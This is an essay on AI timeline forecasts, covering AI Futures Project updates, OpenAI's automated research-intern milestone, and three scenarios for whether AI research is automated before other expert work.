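The newer model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this stage moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

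*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The method takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts 1 so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2, the doubling time at five months and the factor for an automated coder at 20. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

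The result depends on the starting figures. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the automated coder would arrive in late 2027. With Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up, 1.04 times, it would arrive in spring 2030. The AI Futures Project also tried extrapolating revenue and time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge they may have leaned towards answers they already expected.

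The newest forecasts came out on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this is when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

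The new dates come from several methods. Extrapolating the recent growth of AI's research taste linearly gives the second half of 2027, as does extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated. Extrapolating staff reports of their own labour uplift gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their main model in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the median moved earlier, to February 2027. It moved back later when they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2 times.

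Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They responded mainly by changing the forecast, but the surprising result is also some reason to doubt METR's measurement, which is very uncertain. If Tadepalli is right that much of the speedup came from experiment compute, AI itself would account for a speedup of about 1.4 times instead of 1.7. That is still faster than most people expected a year ago, but it would make a superhuman researcher in early 2027 much less likely.

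### From AI research to other work

In the November forecast, AI masters AI research first and other expert work soon afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the second step. He argues that METR's assessment is evidence about automating AI research but can't settle how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that matches top experts in every field. People who expect that to take a long time usually point to obstacles outside the AI companies, such as collecting data about other kinds of work.

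An AI researcher can invent a method that learns from fewer legal cases, but it can't see files that law firms have never shared, and new medical treatments still need trials. If such data are essential, AI research could be automated many years before other jobs. If better methods can largely replace the data, other jobs will follow quickly and the order won't matter much. Tadepalli finds it plausible that work without clear measures of success will slow AI down, but he hasn't decided how much.

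The forum commenter ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how slow progress in judgement would change the forecast. His model separates two kinds of research taste. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The other is knowing whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. In his model, AI matches top experts in June 2027 if it learns both at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, but not until February 2029 if it learns the second only a sixth as fast.

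The model is one person's rough calculation, built with Claude's help, but it shows why even a serious weakness may cause only a modest delay. The model's 20-month delay is short because AI keeps speeding up the rest of the research while its judgement slowly catches up. A weakness that AI can't overcome through more research of the same kind would cause a much longer delay.

### What AI companies have aimed for

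OpenAI has set the clearest targets. In October 2025, Pachocki expected the company to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. The definition includes no minimum success rate. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that take people only a few hours. OpenAI therefore met the target in the sense that its agents can sometimes do such work, though they fail more often than most managers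 would accept from an intern.

OpenAI also reported that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends three days on a failed approach adds three workdays to the total.

The 2028 target is much more demanding, because the automated researcher would choose its own research questions. In the experiment with unpublished papers, agents did badly even though people had given them the questions. If OpenAI meets the target with a system that does choose its own questions, research taste will have been less of an obstacle than it must be for the late-task argument to hold.

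Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems that outperform leading experts in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that a more precise one with intermediate milestones would have been better. It concludes that the prediction probably won't come true. The deadline is still a few months away, but by July the best agent in the Remote Labor Index had automated fewer than one in six freelance projects, so success looks unlikely.

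Company targets are partly goals and partly advertising, so missing one is weak evidence about what is possible. They do show where companies are directing their effort. For example, OpenAI has announced a target date for automating its researchers but none for automating lawyers or architects.

### Three cases

The dates in this table are invented, apart from those in the row of forecasts.

| | AI research early | Late but soon | Late and far off |
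|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AI masters AI research in 2028 and most other office work by 2032 | AI masters most other office work by 2029 and AI research in 2030 | AI masters most other office work by 2040 and AI research in 2045 |
| A forecast close to this | AI Futures Project: a superhuman researcher in 2027 | ronbodkin: slow progress in judgement delays expert-level AI until 2029 | Erdil: AI able to do every remote job around 2045 |
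| Main reason | Fast feedback, plentiful data and strong interest from developers | Research taste comes last, but AI learns every skill quickly | AI lacks several major abilities, and each takes years to develop |
| The world at that point | Software has changed; most other work has not | AI could do most office jobs, but many employers still use people | Employers and governments have had years to adapt |
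| Self-improvement before full automation | A few years of growing speed-ups | Much the same | A long period in which people limit the pace |
| Self-improvement afterwards | Fast at first; then depends on *r* and on data from other fields | Fast at first; then depends on *r* | Possibly a larger jump, from more chips; fewer easy improvements left |

The first two cases put AI research at opposite ends of the order of automation, but most people would experience them similarly. In both, AI begins to do its own research around the end of the decade, and the partial speed-ups have already begun. In the second, governments get a little more warning because AI would visibly take over other office work first, but employers don't get time to reorganise around that change.

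In the third case, the late-task argument's conclusion mostly holds, since self-improvement begins in earnest after the world has lived with capable AI for a long time. This is because progress is slow, and the order of automation matters little. If AI research were automated first, in 2045, and other office work in 2046, people would have had almost as long to prepare, though with less capable AI to help them.

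The third case is also harder to square with what has happened at Anthropic. If progress stayed at just twice its old pace from 2027 to 2045, AI companies would make 36 years of progress in 18. The missing abilities would have to be hard enough to remain out of reach despite that progress. They might be if computation stops growing because it has become too expensive, as Besiroglu expects, or if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In either case, progress would visibly slow well before 2045.

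We should be able to tell the first two cases apart sooner. AI research is coming early in the order of automation if agents begin to write papers that expert graders would accept while still failing at most freelance projects, and late if they can do most of those projects but the graders still reject their papers.
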